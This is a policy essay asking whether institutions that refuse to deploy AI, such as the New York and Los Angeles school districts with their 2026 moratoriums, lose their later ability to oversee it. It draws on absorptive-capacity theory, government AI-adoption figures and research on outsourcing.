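# Does refusing to deploy AI erode an institution's later capacity to oversee it?

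## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Some public institutions decide not to use artificial intelligence, either at all or for certain kinds of work, but they still have to deal with it. A school system that keeps chatbots out of its classrooms still buys software from companies that build them in, and a financial regulator that bars its own staff from using AI still has to supervise banks that trade with it. Some institutions will also reverse the decision later, perhaps under pressure. A common worry is that an institution without experience of AI becomes worse at judging it, so that a decision made out of caution ends up weakening control. The worry is plausible but hard to test, because it combines several kinds of refusal and several different abilities, and because a shortage of money or staff might do the damage attributed to the refusal.

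The two largest school districts in the United States made decisions of this kind in early September 2026. New York City declared a one-year moratorium on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) in software used by pupils from its classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high-school students may use five approved tools in supervised pilots. Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave as his reason that children need teachers and human connection to learn, and said the city would spend the year studying the technology's effects. Los Angeles barred all its students from generative AI on district devices for a year. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose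 AI Moratoriums*, puts their number at about 378,000. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reported that software was already blocking the tools when officials announced the change, which surprised the school board and parents. The district already had some experience with AI, having launched its own platform, Ed, in March 2024. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, notes that the platform later failed.

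Enforcing a ban on classroom AI takes oversight, and New York had less of it than its ban needed. The city said it would drop 38 programs or switch off their AI features. But the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, acknowledged that more AI might already be in use, because companies add it to existing products through updates. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that he appealed to vendors to tell the city when they do so. City officials had admitted they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). The district's standard software review covers data privacy and security. In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, Samuels promises to build the capacity to check for algorithmic bias and whether a tool helps pupils learn. The moratorium cannot have caused these gaps, because they existed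 before it. Anyone who later finds weak oversight in an institution that refused AI should therefore check whether it predates the refusal.

### Kinds of refusal, and who is refusing

Refusing to deploy AI means deciding not to use it in an institution's own work, so an agency that is merely slow to adopt AI does not count as refusing.

The widest refusal covers all AI, but few institutions could carry one out now because so much ordinary software includes it. A narrower refusal covers particular tasks. New York's teachers may plan lessons with AI, but Samuels rules out its use for grading, monitoring behaviour and decisions about a pupil's placement or promotion. An institution may also refuse one supplier's product, as the New York and Los Angeles districts both did when they blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23. Or it may pause its use of AI and set a date for deciding again.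 New York expects recommendations from an advisory coalition in April 2027, and Los Angeles is reviewing its AI policies while its ban is in force (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). These kinds of refusal overlap, and New York's moratorium is both a pause and a refusal of certain tasks.

How much practice an institution gives up depends on the kind of refusal it chooses. An agency that turns down one supplier can learn nearly as much from another. If an institution refuses AI only for certain tasks, some of its staff will still work with AI, but they may not be the people who would oversee it. A year's pause sets an institution back more when the technology is changing, as AI has been.

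Institutions also differ in what they will have to oversee. A user of AI, such as a school district or a benefits office, is responsible for the systems in its own services. If it refuses AI, it has no such systems to oversee and gets no practice running them. A regulator oversees AI that other organisations run, so if it refuses to use AI, its staff lose practice but their caseload stays the same. An armed force may face an opponent's AI, on which it can impose no conditions. It can study that system, anticipate how it will fail and try to counter it, but it can oversee in the full sense only the AI that it fields itself or may have to field in a hurry.

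### What oversight capacity consists of

Oversight capacity is the ability to evaluate an AI system, set conditions on it, notice when it fails, and correct or stop it. It requires skilled staff who can design a test, read the results and argue with a supplier's engineers. They need access, meaning permission and the technical means to run, test or inspect the system. They also need testing tools, including suitable data and enough computing power. Overseers must know how systems fail when hurried people rely on them for real cases over months, and they need legal authority to demand information, impose conditions or order a halt.

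Refusing to deploy AI affects some of these components much more than others. It does not change legal authority, which comes from legislation. An institution can buy testing tools and employ skilled staff without deploying anything, although good engineers may not want to work where they cannot use current technology. A statute can secure access for a regulator that uses no AI, but an institution that would have obtained access through a purchase contract loses it by not buying. The component most directly at risk is knowledge of how AI systems fail in use.

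Authority achieves little without the other components. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it has complied. They propose the term "digital statecraft" for the art of governing well under these conditions, and distinguish governing *over* digital systems from governing *with* them. They argue that a state needs both ability and legitimacy for each, and that a state with only legitimacy suffers from "institutional impotence".

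Engin and colleagues define ability to include the power to *use* digital systems, as well as the power to understand, inspect, contest, enforce and adapt. By that definition, an institution that refuses AI lacks part of the ability from the outset, and no evidence could show otherwise. Testing the claim therefore requires excluding use from the definition of oversight capacity and treating it as a possible cause of that capacity. They add that declining to deploy a system that would materially improve people's lives also fails the public. That may well be right, but worse service is a separate harm from weaker oversight.

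### The claim as a chain

The claim has four steps. An institution that refuses to deploy AI gets less practice with it. It therefore knows less about AI, and so evaluates AI systems less well. Once AI becomes unavoidable, it cannot close the gap in time. All four steps have to hold, so good evidence against any one of them defeats the claim for that institution. The comparison is with the same institution had it not refused, which nobody can observe directly.

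Refusing to deploy AI does not always mean getting less practice with it, although that step in the argument looks almost true by definition. An institution can keep AI out of its services and still pay people to test it every day. An agency can also deploy a system that a contractor built and runs, so that its own staff hardly touch it. Records of how staff spend their time would settle whether refusal reduces practice. If testers in a refusing institution work with AI systems as much as their counterparts elsewhere, the argument fails at its first step.

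Practice must then teach something that other sources do not. Research on absorptive capacity (an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge, which depends on what it already knows) gives some reason to expect that it does. The case for this step would be weaker if evaluators who had never deployed a system could predict its failures as well as its users can, or if users learned little from using it. New York's experience hints at the second. Gould notes that after the city retreated from its ChatGPT ban in 2023, it had no AI policy for three years while some teachers experimented with the tools in class. At the end of that period, officials still had little data on use, and they still did not check whether a tool taught anything when they reviewed software. Whatever the teachers learned seems not to have reached the people who approve software. A district that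 had set out to collect those lessons might have done better.

Using a system may also not teach people what they need to know to evaluate it. A teacher who works with a tutoring program every day will learn that it makes mistakes with fractions, but finding out whether it treats pupils of different backgrounds differently takes a designed test over many cases. One could plant faults in a system and give it to two teams, one from an institution that uses AI and one from an institution that does not. If both teams found the same number of faults, the third step would fail. Use could even make people worse evaluators through deskilling (losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it).

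The last step concerns time, and it depends on how long an institution needs to build capacity and how much warning it gets. A late starter that hired, borrowed or trained competent overseers before any serious harm occurred would be evidence against this step. Rapid progress in AI shortens the warning, but it also makes old experience obsolete, so an early user's extra years may give it less of an advantage over a late one than they seem to.

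### The argument from slow adoption

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that the US federal government should not wait to adopt AI. Private-sector job listings were by then four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense alone accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. Vaintrob expects the gap between government and business to widen because organisations that use AI well gain money and expertise that help them use it better. If AI improves at an accelerating rate, an agency that stays two years behind the leaders will also fall further behind in what it can do.

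A government in that position may be unable to respond to emergencies caused by AI, which could arrive quickly and be hard to understand. AI companies could start taking consequential actions that regulators neither follow nor supervise. On this argument, agencies have to build the capacity beforehand because hiring, vetting and training staff and replacing sensitive computer systems all take time.

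Vaintrob also worries about democratic oversight. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying, and companies that supply it to government can use their position to escape scrutiny. An agency without experienced staff cannot oversee its supplier or judge whether a rival product would serve it better. Power may also shift within government to whichever bodies master the technology, without anyone having planned it.

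The essay's argument about rushed adoption comes closest to addressing refusal. Pressure to automate will probably grow, and a crisis can lead agencies that have been slow to adopt AI to do so suddenly. They would then cut corners on testing and security. They would also have fewer suppliers and less bargaining power, and the systems available would be more capable and therefore more dangerous to install untested. An agency that starts early can build expertise, try systems in stages and add safeguards as it goes.

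Vaintrob also worries about careless adoption. Whoever controls a government's AI systems might steer its decisions or reach its sensitive data, and growing reliance on AI could weaken oversight of the companies that sell it. Even steady adoption might dull officials' sense of the risks. Vaintrob therefore rejects any general policy of speeding up or slowing down adoption, and instead recommends hiring technical staff, building in-house testing capacity, separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it, and keeping backup systems with people able to step in. In case government stays slow anyway, Vaintrob suggests independent auditors who could stand in for the state, and standby teams of experts whom agencies could borrow in an emergency. Much of this requires no deployment, since an agency that refused AI could still hire the staff, build the testing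 capacity and arrange for a standby team.

Readers of the essay objected that a lack of willingness holds back AI regulation more than a lack of competence does. Officials who depend on AI in their daily work would hesitate to restrict the companies that supply it, much as a government that runs on one firm's office software would find it hard to ban that software. The author replied that regulation needs both competence and willingness, and that undue influence would be worse if the government had no expertise of its own or relied on a single supplier. That seems right, but the safeguards in this reply are expertise and a choice of suppliers, and an institution can have a good deal of both without deploying AI widely.

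Readers also complained that the essay asserts, without evidence, that gradual adoption is safer than a rapid scale-up. The author remained confident of this but added no evidence, so the objection stands. They also asked why a conspicuous failure would push agencies towards AI. The author meant failures of the old ways of working, such as a humiliating breach of government computers followed by an order to modernise at once.

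The essay describes agencies that are slow, so it offers only limited evidence about refusal. The causes it lists for their slowness include scarce technical talent, insufficient funding, convoluted procurement and outdated computer systems. Each of these would weaken oversight even in an agency that used AI heavily, but an institution that could deploy AI and chooses not to may have none of these problems. If agencies that use little AI oversee it badly, that would therefore be weak evidence about refusal until someone had accounted for money and staff. The essay's warning about haste applies better to refusal, because a refusal can end as suddenly as a delay. New York blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, and by May, as Mills Rodrigo recounts, the chancellor at the time was ready to embrace it.

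### Understanding a technology and operating it

Caputo (2026) makes a legal version of the argument in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*: "Agencies that cannot understand how regulated entities operate cannot effectively oversee them." Caputo expects advanced AI to widen the gap between companies' tools and those of their regulators. The article is mainly about a broader problem. Government needs experts to deal with complex technology, but the more expert it becomes, the less courts, Congress and the public can follow what it does. Caputo proposes a "scrutable" state, whose reasoning outsiders can follow, partly with the help of AI. Agencies would use AI to process large numbers of claims and comments, and their overseers would use it to question the results. A dossier for each system would record its purpose, testing and changes, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited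 their systems to a set standard.

Refusal could also hurt oversight in a second way. A court or legislature that will not use AI might lack a tool for reading what a large agency has produced, and more knowledge of the technology, practice or better training would not fix that.

Caputo's own history is evidence against the need for practice. Massachusetts set up a railway commission in 1869, and Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. Their specialists made sense of the railways without running trains, using statistics, standard accounts and the telegraph, which the railways also used. The federal commission was weak at first because it lacked authority, although it had experts and information. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given it the power to set rates, and for some years it did little more than collect data, until Congress expressly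 granted the power in 1906. Railways are an imperfect guide to AI, since accounts are easier to read than the workings of a large model, and commissioners who used the telegraph had adopted at least some of the technology of the day.

### How much AI the US government uses

The federal government is moving away from refusal. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 3,611 uses of AI at 41 agencies in 2025, which is 69 per cent more than in 2024 and five times the number in 2023. Agencies classed 445 of these uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output serves as the principal basis for a consequential decision. Agencies report these figures themselves, and clearer reporting instructions probably explain some of the growth. The count also leaves out AI that the Department of Government Efficiency deployed.

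Thirteen large agencies reported 76 per cent of the uses, up from 69 per cent a year earlier, and five of them reported more than half. Large agencies averaged 211 uses, midsize agencies 48 and small agencies five. These differences cannot test the claim, because a small agency with five uses has not refused AI, and comparing its oversight with that of a large agency would mostly measure size.

Heavy use of AI does not guarantee good oversight either. According to Brookings, more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of the risk information that the White House budget office requires. These gaps are a poor sign in agencies that have practice with AI, though they do not prove that the agencies lack the ability to oversee it. Contractors may also hold much of that practice, since they helped develop 72 per cent of the fully deployed systems whose developer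 is recorded. The government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise from the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026, compared with 318 listings that specified AI skills in 2024 alone.

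## Work out what using AI would teach the overseer

Heavy use of AI does not guarantee good oversight, so an institution deciding whether to refuse AI needs to know what its staff would learn by using it, and whether they could learn the same things another way. The theory of absorptive capacity gives the best-developed reason to expect that they would learn something from use. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal developed it around 1990 to explain how companies learn from rivals, universities and suppliers, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to oversight by regulators or schools.

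### How prior knowledge makes learning easier

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) begins with how individuals learn. People store new facts by linking them to concepts they already hold, so someone who knows a subject well learns about new developments in it more easily. In one experiment the paper cites, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning it as their first programming language, partly because the Pascal students already understood the concepts behind it.

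Brief exposure does not have this effect. Cohen and Levinthal cite the psychologist Harry Harlow, who suggested that learners carry little over to a new type of problem if they stop practicing the previous type before they have reliably mastered it. An inspector who attends a half-day demonstration of a chatbot would probably gain little to build on, and one who takes part in a pilot that ends after a few weeks might not gain much more.

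The prior knowledge also has to be related to the new knowledge, though it need not come from the same technology. Staff at a financial regulator who already check banks' statistical models know that a model can do well on the data used to build it and badly on other data. Much of that knowledge applies to AI. An institution that refuses AI can therefore still have much of the background needed to learn about it. An institution with no quantitative staff could use AI for years without acquiring that background.

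Cohen and Levinthal describe several ways firms build absorptive capacity. Firms gain it as a by-product of their own research. They also gain it from manufacturing, because people who make a product can recognise a better way of making it. They can also invest in it directly by sending staff for advanced technical training. Using AI in an agency's daily work most resembles manufacturing, while testing AI systems, which requires no deployment, is closer to research.

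They also see a drawback in learning by doing. An organisation gets better at what it already does, but it does not gain the variety of knowledge that helps people understand something new, and concentrating on one activity may even reduce that variety. An agency that had spent three years perfecting its use of a chatbot to draft letters would know that chatbot well. But it might be hardly better placed to judge an AI agent that makes payments than an agency that had never used a chatbot.

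An organisation can know less than its members do, because knowledge has to pass from the people who pick it up to the people who need it. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", staff who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues. A regulator's small AI unit would do this job. But colleagues must know enough to follow the translation, and when a field is changing fast and unpredictably, a central unit may not know who needs what information. In such fields, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside knowledge. This supports letting ordinary staff work with AI, but doing so does not ensure that anyone collects what they learn, as New York's classroom experiments showed.

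An institution that refused AI might plan to hire experts once it needed them. Cohen and Levinthal think this works only up to a point, because specialists also need to know the organisation's procedures, problems and outside contacts, much of which is unwritten. Research they cite found considerable delays in integrating new technical staff. A machine-learning engineer who joined a benefits office would need time to learn benefits law and how claims go wrong. The office's existing staff know these things whether or not they use AI. After a refusal, the office would have to hire technical experts and give them time to learn the rest, which is slower than hiring alone but much easier than starting from nothing.

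### The equation and an example

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argue that firms do research partly to create innovations and partly to be able to learn from others. Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates their equation for the knowledge that a firm gains:

z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)

Here z is the amount a firm adds to its stock of knowledge in one period, and M is its investment in its own research. ΣMⱼ is the total research of the other firms in its industry, and θ is the fraction of it that leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as from universities and government laboratories. The firm's absorptive capacity, γ, is the share of the available outside knowledge that it takes in and uses. Both θ and γ lie between zero and one.

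M adds to the firm's knowledge directly and raises γ, although each further unit of research raises γ by less than the one before. How much γ rises also depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to learn.

Suppose a regulator's small technical team does ten units of its own AI testing and study a year (M = 10). AI companies do 1,000 units of research, of which 30 per cent leaks out, and universities add another 100, so 400 units of outside knowledge are available. Dreyfus calculates absorptive capacity, the share of this knowledge the regulator can absorb, as γ = 1 − e^(−M/d), where d is the difficulty of learning. If d is 40, γ is about 0.22. The regulator then absorbs 88 units from outside and gains 98 in total, about nine-tenths of it from other people's work. A regulator with no technical team has an M of zero, so its γ is also zero and it gains nothing.

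The table shows how each regulator's yearly gain changes when one assumption changes at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Regulator with a technical team | Regulator without one |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 98 | 0 |
| Twice as much outside knowledge is available | 187 | 0 |
| Outside knowledge is twice as difficult to learn | 57 | 0 |
| A tenth of outside knowledge takes no skill to absorb | 130 | 40 |

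When outside knowledge doubles, the gap between the regulators nearly doubles too, which is one reason to worry more about lost capacity in AI than in a field that changes slowly. But the zeros are too low, since even an agency without engineers can read a newspaper report about a faulty system. *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush* (Grünfeld, 2001) allows for some knowledge to reach firms without any effort, like "manna from heaven". The last row applies that idea to the example, and the regulator without a team now gains 40 units, still less than a third of the other's gain.

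Deployment is not a variable in the equation, so it can raise a regulator's gain only by adding to M, the work its own staff do to understand the technology. A regulator that refused AI but kept its testers working would get the results in the first column of numbers. One that bought an AI system and left all the work to a contractor would get the results in the second. In this model, the danger is doing no technical work, which may or may not accompany a refusal.

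Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, find two weaknesses in Cohen and Levinthal's original model. First, the fraction of outside knowledge that a firm absorbs in the model depends on its own research but not on how much research other firms do. Second, Cohen and Levinthal assume that a firm's own research always helps it learn more as outside knowledge becomes harder to absorb. Leahy and Neary think this is plausible for fairly easy knowledge but not for knowledge that is almost impossible to absorb. In their more general model, a firm's research helps it learn only when absorbing outside knowledge is neither effortless nor impossible.

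Using AI should help an agency most with questions that are difficult but open to study, such as how often a system makes mistakes on the agency's own cases. An agency can read a supplier's published terms without having used a chatbot, and even long use won't reveal what the supplier has kept secret about the training data.

### What the data tested

Cohen and Levinthal tested their model on American manufacturing. They combined Federal Trade Commission figures on research spending from 1975 to 1977, covering 1,719 business units in 318 firms, with a survey of research laboratory managers. The managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven fields of science were to technical progress in their line of business. They also rated the importance of outside sources such as universities and suppliers.

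The data did not show how much any firm had learned. Cohen and Levinthal reasoned that if research helps firms learn, firms should do more of it where there is much to learn and the learning is hard. Findings in basic science are seldom aimed at a particular firm's needs, so a firm has to know more to use them than to use findings in applied science. An industry in which basic science was more relevant should therefore spend more on research relative to sales. The results matched this prediction. In one version of the analysis, the coefficient was 0.189 for basic science and −0.080 for applied science, and the difference was statistically significant under all three methods. The results for computer science, which they had classed as applied, were more like those for some of the basic sciences, and they suggest that the field's rapid progress made it harder to follow.

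The effects of outside knowledge sources on firms' research spending followed roughly the order they had predicted. Spending rose most with the importance of universities, then government laboratories, then materials suppliers, and least with that of equipment suppliers, though some differences between adjacent sources were not statistically significant. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where more of their rivals' knowledge leaked out. Economists had traditionally expected leaks to reduce spending, because they let rivals profit from a firm's work.

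These results fit the theory, but Cohen and Levinthal had to infer learning from spending, and that inference is open to doubt. Grünfeld modelled two competing firms, each aware that its research may help the other. In the model, a strong learning effect led the firms to do less research unless the market was small, so spending can fall even when firms learn a great deal from research.

Leahy and Neary list later studies that support the theory with other kinds of data, including one of industries in thirteen OECD countries and another of drug companies. *R&D/Returns Causality* raises a problem with the usual statistical evidence, which finds that firms doing more research also gain more from their rivals' research. A firm that does half of its industry's research should have little to learn from rivals that each do a twentieth, so the statistics may instead reflect innate differences between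 firms. Any comparison of public agencies would have the same problem. A well-run agency is likely both to adopt AI sooner and to oversee it better, so a researcher could easily mistake its general competence for a benefit of adoption.

### Lockout

Cohen and Levinthal argue that an organisation that stops learning in a fast-moving field may never again be able to take in and use new knowledge there, however valuable. They call this lockout. It is the most alarming part of the theory, but neither the equation nor the test bears directly on it, because the equation covers a single period and the test compared industries over the same few years.

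They give two reasons. First, an organisation that lacks knowledge of a field cannot tell which developments matter, so it does not revise its opinion of the field and sees no reason to invest in learning about it. Second, because learning accumulates, an organisation that did not start early must spend more to reach a given level of understanding. Even if its managers eventually notice what they have missed, they may reasonably decide that catching up is not worth the money. Lockout can therefore happen even when managers judge the value of knowledge sensibly from what they already know.

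An organisation's ambition can decline as well. Cohen and Levinthal expect that an organisation with high absorptive capacity will set its goals by what the technology makes possible, while one with low capacity will wait until something goes wrong. A regulator with low capacity would investigate AI after a scandal and then return to its other work.

Their brief examples concern companies that lost, or were feared to have lost, the ability to make or sell a product. The chemical company Monsanto stopped making a type of silicon, and the political economist Robert Reich feared that it could never return because each generation of the technology built on the last. A number of calculator companies left the market when electronics replaced electromechanical parts. These companies might still have employed people who could tell a good calculator from a bad one, and an overseer needs only that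 ability.

There are other reasons to doubt that refusing to deploy AI would lead to lockout. Cohen and Levinthal describe organisations that stop investing in learning, but an institution can refuse AI and keep investing. Their first reason depends on nobody noticing what has changed, whereas a deliberate refusal usually follows some debate about the technology. New York's moratorium, for example, comes with a year of study and a date for new recommendations. Public bodies also face outside pressure. A legislature can order a regulator to build technical capacity even when the regulator sees no need, and journalists or the courts may force it to consider the subject. A refusal is most likely to end in lockout when it has no review date, the institution has also let its technical staff go, and nobody outside is watching it.

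The second reason, the rising cost of catching up, is harder to dismiss. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, discuss it for whole economies, where latecomers have an advantage as well as a handicap. A country far behind the leaders makes a bigger jump each time one of its industries catches up, because it can adopt in one step what others took years to develop. But in some models, catching up also takes more skilled workers the further behind the country falls. Whether a country converges on the leaders or stagnates depends on which effect is larger. An agency that adopts AI late could likewise skip several generations that earlier users had struggled with, if it could recruit people able to judge the current one.

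Recruitment may be the weak point, because skilled people tend to go where other skilled people already are. Aghion and Jaravel report research finding that the movement of skilled workers towards more advanced US states accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the effect of education spending on growth. Agencies differ from states, and engineers choose employers for many reasons, but an institution that lost its few technical staff while refusing to deploy AI might find the first replacement the hardest to attract.

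### Evaluating knowledge and using it

Cohen and Levinthal treat judging new information and applying it "to commercial ends" as parts of a single capacity. The economists Ashish Arora and Alfonso Gambardella later separated the ability to evaluate outside knowledge from the ability to use it, linking evaluation to scientific knowledge and use to technological capability. An overseer mainly needs the ability to evaluate. A food inspector, for example, has to recognise a dangerous kitchen but does not have to run a restaurant. If practice with AI mostly improves an agency's ability to use it, refusing to deploy AI would make the agency somewhat less efficient but leave its oversight much the same.

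Shaker Zahra and Gerard George instead distinguished potential capacity from realised capacity, as *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory for Public Service Organizations* (Butler and Ferlie, 2019) explains. An organisation has potential capacity if it can acquire and understand outside knowledge, and realised capacity if it can combine that knowledge with what it already knows and use the result. Both matter for oversight. A regulator whose analysts read every technical paper on AI but whose inspectors still use an old checklist has potential capacity but very little realised capacity. It could close that gap without using AI in its own work, by rewriting the checklist, training the inspectors and trying the new procedure on a real company.

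Popularity has made the concept of absorptive capacity vague. Lane, Koka and Pathak reviewed 289 papers on it and complained of "reification", meaning that researchers treated the term as settled and fitted it to their own purposes without working out a shared definition. They also thought the original version was too closely tied to research and development. Researchers still measure the concept in very different ways. Cohen and Levinthal looked at research spending, while others have asked managers to rate their own departments or have followed a project as it developed. A finding based on one measure may not hold for another, and none of these measures shows whether an organisation can spot a fault in somebody else's machine.

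### Whether a finished product teaches its buyer

Cohen and Levinthal's data cover firms that did their own research. An agency that licenses an AI product is a customer, and some of their remarks suggest that customers have less to learn. Cohen and Levinthal expect a technology that comes complete inside a piece of equipment to spread faster than one that demands expertise from its users, and they mention faster spread as an expected benefit of making computers "user friendly". If a product spreads quickly because people can use it without learning much, using it is unlikely to teach them much about how it works. A caseworker can get a useful letter from a chatbot within minutes without learning anything about its weaknesses.

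The manufacturing data weakly support the same conclusion. Of the kinds of knowledge they cover, knowledge from equipment suppliers is the closest to a finished product, and firms' research spending rose least with its importance. Firms could apparently benefit from what the equipment makers knew without doing much research to understand it. If the same is true of AI, an institution could benefit from using it without much research, but this gives no reason to think that buying AI builds expertise.

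What people learn from a deployed system depends on the job they do with it. A caseworker who accepts or rejects its suggestions learns only about the errors she notices. The people who connect the system to the agency's records, choose its settings, log its errors and investigate complaints learn much more about how it fails. If the supplier does all of this work, the supplier learns most of this instead of the agency. Two agencies could deploy the same product and know very different amounts about it a year later.

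Using AI can teach an institution things that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory test. Staff may stop checking the system's answers towards the end of a long shift. An update may change the results for an unusual group of claimants whom nobody thought to include in the test, or the supplier may be slow to correct mistakes. An overseer needs to know such things, but it does not have to discover them through its own use. Cohen and Levinthal count knowing who has useful expertise, inside or outside the organisation, as an important kind of knowledge. A regulator can visit several companies that use AI, read their incident reports and interview their staff, and it may see a wider range of failures than any one company does. A school district that refuses AI cannot demand this access from other districts and would have to rely on their willingness to share.

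Before concluding that refusal would deprive it of practice it needs, an institution could list the judgements it will have to make and ask how anyone would learn to make them. For example, a benefits office might decline to use AI to detect fraud but expect to have to adopt it eventually. It can find out whether a system wrongly flags certain groups by testing it on past cases with known outcomes, without using it on live claims, and can repeat the test after each update to see whether the results have changed. To learn whether caseworkers will overrule a wrong flag under pressure, it needs to watch people using the system, either in a limited trial of its own or at another office. Only a few items on the list are likely to require deployment, and for those the office should ask whether a small trial would be enough.

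This reasoning depends on the institution doing the alternative work. People have to notice some of a deployed system's problems, because claims go wrong and members of the public complain. But managers can cut a testing programme in a bad year without anyone outside noticing. An institution that would never pay for serious testing may therefore learn more by deploying AI.

### Studies of public bodies

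Research on absorptive capacity in government is mostly about organisations that adopt something for their own use. Butler and Ferlie worked with a police force and a local education partnership in England. Both were having trouble with relationships inside project teams and lacked the in-house knowledge to solve the problem. With the researchers' help, their staff created tools for mapping who was involved in a project and winning over people who resisted it. They tested the tools on one project, adapted them and passed them on to others. Butler and Ferlie conclude that capacity developed gradually and depended on skilled project managers who could get round routines that blocked new ideas.

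That finding is useful for anyone setting up an AI unit, since it suggests that middle managers decide whether new knowledge spreads beyond the people who first acquire it. But it provides little evidence about what an institution loses by refusing to use AI, because neither organisation had refused anything or was judging someone else's technology, and the researchers were helping to bring about the change they studied.

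A national survey asked chief information officers and IT managers in US state governments about their departments' ability to take in new information. For the whole group, both the department's outside environment and its internal culture helped predict the answers. Among the chief information officers alone, only the environment did. The survey recorded what these officials believed about their departments but did not test whether they could judge a new technology correctly.

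The Flemish government is a slightly closer example of an institution with limited experience. Researchers studied it to learn how public bodies acquire the knowledge they need to adopt open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and change. The government made relatively little use of such software, but it had not refused to use it. It had also outsourced most of its IT work, which could explain a lack of knowledge at least as well as low use could. Success in this research also meant adopting the software, so a department that studied it carefully and sensibly turned it down would not have counted.

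Laviniki, Cunha and colleagues (2026), in *Capacidade absortiva no setor público*, reviewed the public-sector literature from 2010 to 2026. They found 131 studies and kept about twenty, on subjects including police reform in Puerto Rico, public leisure services, state-owned companies and the management of freshwater ecosystems. They describe AI as something for governments to adopt, and high absorptive capacity as helping them do so. None of the studies they list is about whether an institution can oversee technology that others operate. The literature gives some reason to think that knowledge helps public bodies adopt AI, which is close to the reverse of the claim that adopting AI gives them the knowledge to oversee it.

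The review by Laviniki and colleagues finds that public bodies lose knowledge when elections bring new priorities or when leaders leave, and that this can interrupt learning that had been accumulating. Cohen and Levinthal's argument for starting early depends on an organisation keeping enough of what it learns to build on it. An agency that deployed AI and then lost the people who ran it could end up knowing less than one that refused AI and kept the same few testers for five years.

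## Find out who does the institution's technical work

Governments have often lost technical staff while using more technology than before. This loss, called hollowing-out, usually follows outsourcing, cuts or closures. An assessor should check for it before blaming weak oversight on a refusal to deploy AI, because an institution without engineers will judge AI badly whether or not it uses any. Most hollowed-out institutions kept using technology and paid contractors to run it, so they also offer a rough test of whether using technology preserves knowledge of it.

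### How contracting out can feed on itself

Suppose a benefits office hires a firm to run the software that calculates its payments. Its own programmers then have little programming to do, and the experienced ones leave. Their successors manage a contract for work they have never done. When the contract comes up for renewal, the office must specify what the next system has to do, compare the bids and check that the winner delivers. It can no longer do this well, so it pays a second firm for advice or extends the first firm's contract. Its staff then learn still less, and the office needs even more help at the next renewal.

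Britain's National Audit Office found several of these steps when it reviewed the government's use of consultants for *Lessons learned* (2025). Departments told the auditors that pay restrictions and intermittent hiring limits made it hard to recruit and keep skilled staff, and some hired consultants to fill the gaps. Civil servants could learn the work from the consultants, but officials often leave this until the end of a project, when both sides are already thinking about the next problem, and then shorten or skip it. Staff turnover, vague contracts and consultants' wish to protect their intellectual property also get in the way.

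The auditors could not trace the last step, in which a department keeps buying the same help, because departments' records are too inconsistent to show which gaps they repeatedly pay to fill. Even so, the auditors advise departments not to hire consultants repeatedly for the same task.

Outsourcing does not have to end this way. A department can outsource a lot of its work and still be what the auditors call an "intelligent client", meaning it knows what results it wants and can hold a supplier to them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive used consultants to help set up a new regulator for building safety because it lacked the staff and skills to do so alone. Consultants and civil servants worked in one team, and the Executive considers the arrangement a great success. This is its own judgement of how the team worked together, and it does not measure what the civil servants could do after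 the consultants left.

### The argument over consultancies

In *The Big Con* (2023), the economists Mazzucato and Collington argue that governments rely so heavily on consultancies that they fail to develop their own skills. They accuse the firms of overselling their expertise. The consulting industry was worth more than $900 billion in 2021, about nine times as much as in 1999, according to LSE's *Book review* (2024). The book's argument fits the theory of absorptive capacity, since a department that buys finished advice skips the work that would have taught its staff. Mazzucato and Collington want governments to rebuild their own capabilities, evaluate the results of contracts better and make consultancies declare conflicts of interest.

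Critics have mostly attacked the evidence. French parliamentarians blamed McKinsey for its part in a slow vaccine roll-out. The interviewer in The Irish Times' *Mariana Mazzucato* (2023) asked how anyone could know that the roll-out would not have gone worse without the firm. Mazzucato replied that such firms have no expertise in the areas they advise on. That would be a good reason not to hire them, but it doesn't answer the interviewer's question. Kris Yotam's wiki entry on *The Big Con* reports that some reviewers also found the book's idea of "value" unclear and its evidence from outside the English-speaking world thin.

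In the National Audit Office's survey, 86 per cent of British officials who answered the question called consultants' contribution valuable. Only 48 officials answered it, though, and they came from commercial teams or were responsible for hiring consultants, so many were in effect rating their own decisions. The answers are also compatible with Mazzucato and Collington's argument, because a consultant can deliver a good project and leave the department knowing no more than it did before.

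Spending figures don't establish who does the technical work either. The auditors compared four sources of data on central government departments' consultancy spending in 2022–23, and the totals ranged from £1.34 billion to £2.23 billion. Growth since 2017–18 was about 2 per cent in the Treasury's data but nearly 60 per cent in a spending-analysis system that the government also uses. Departments define consultancy differently, and a single contract may combine advice, routine services and temporary staff.

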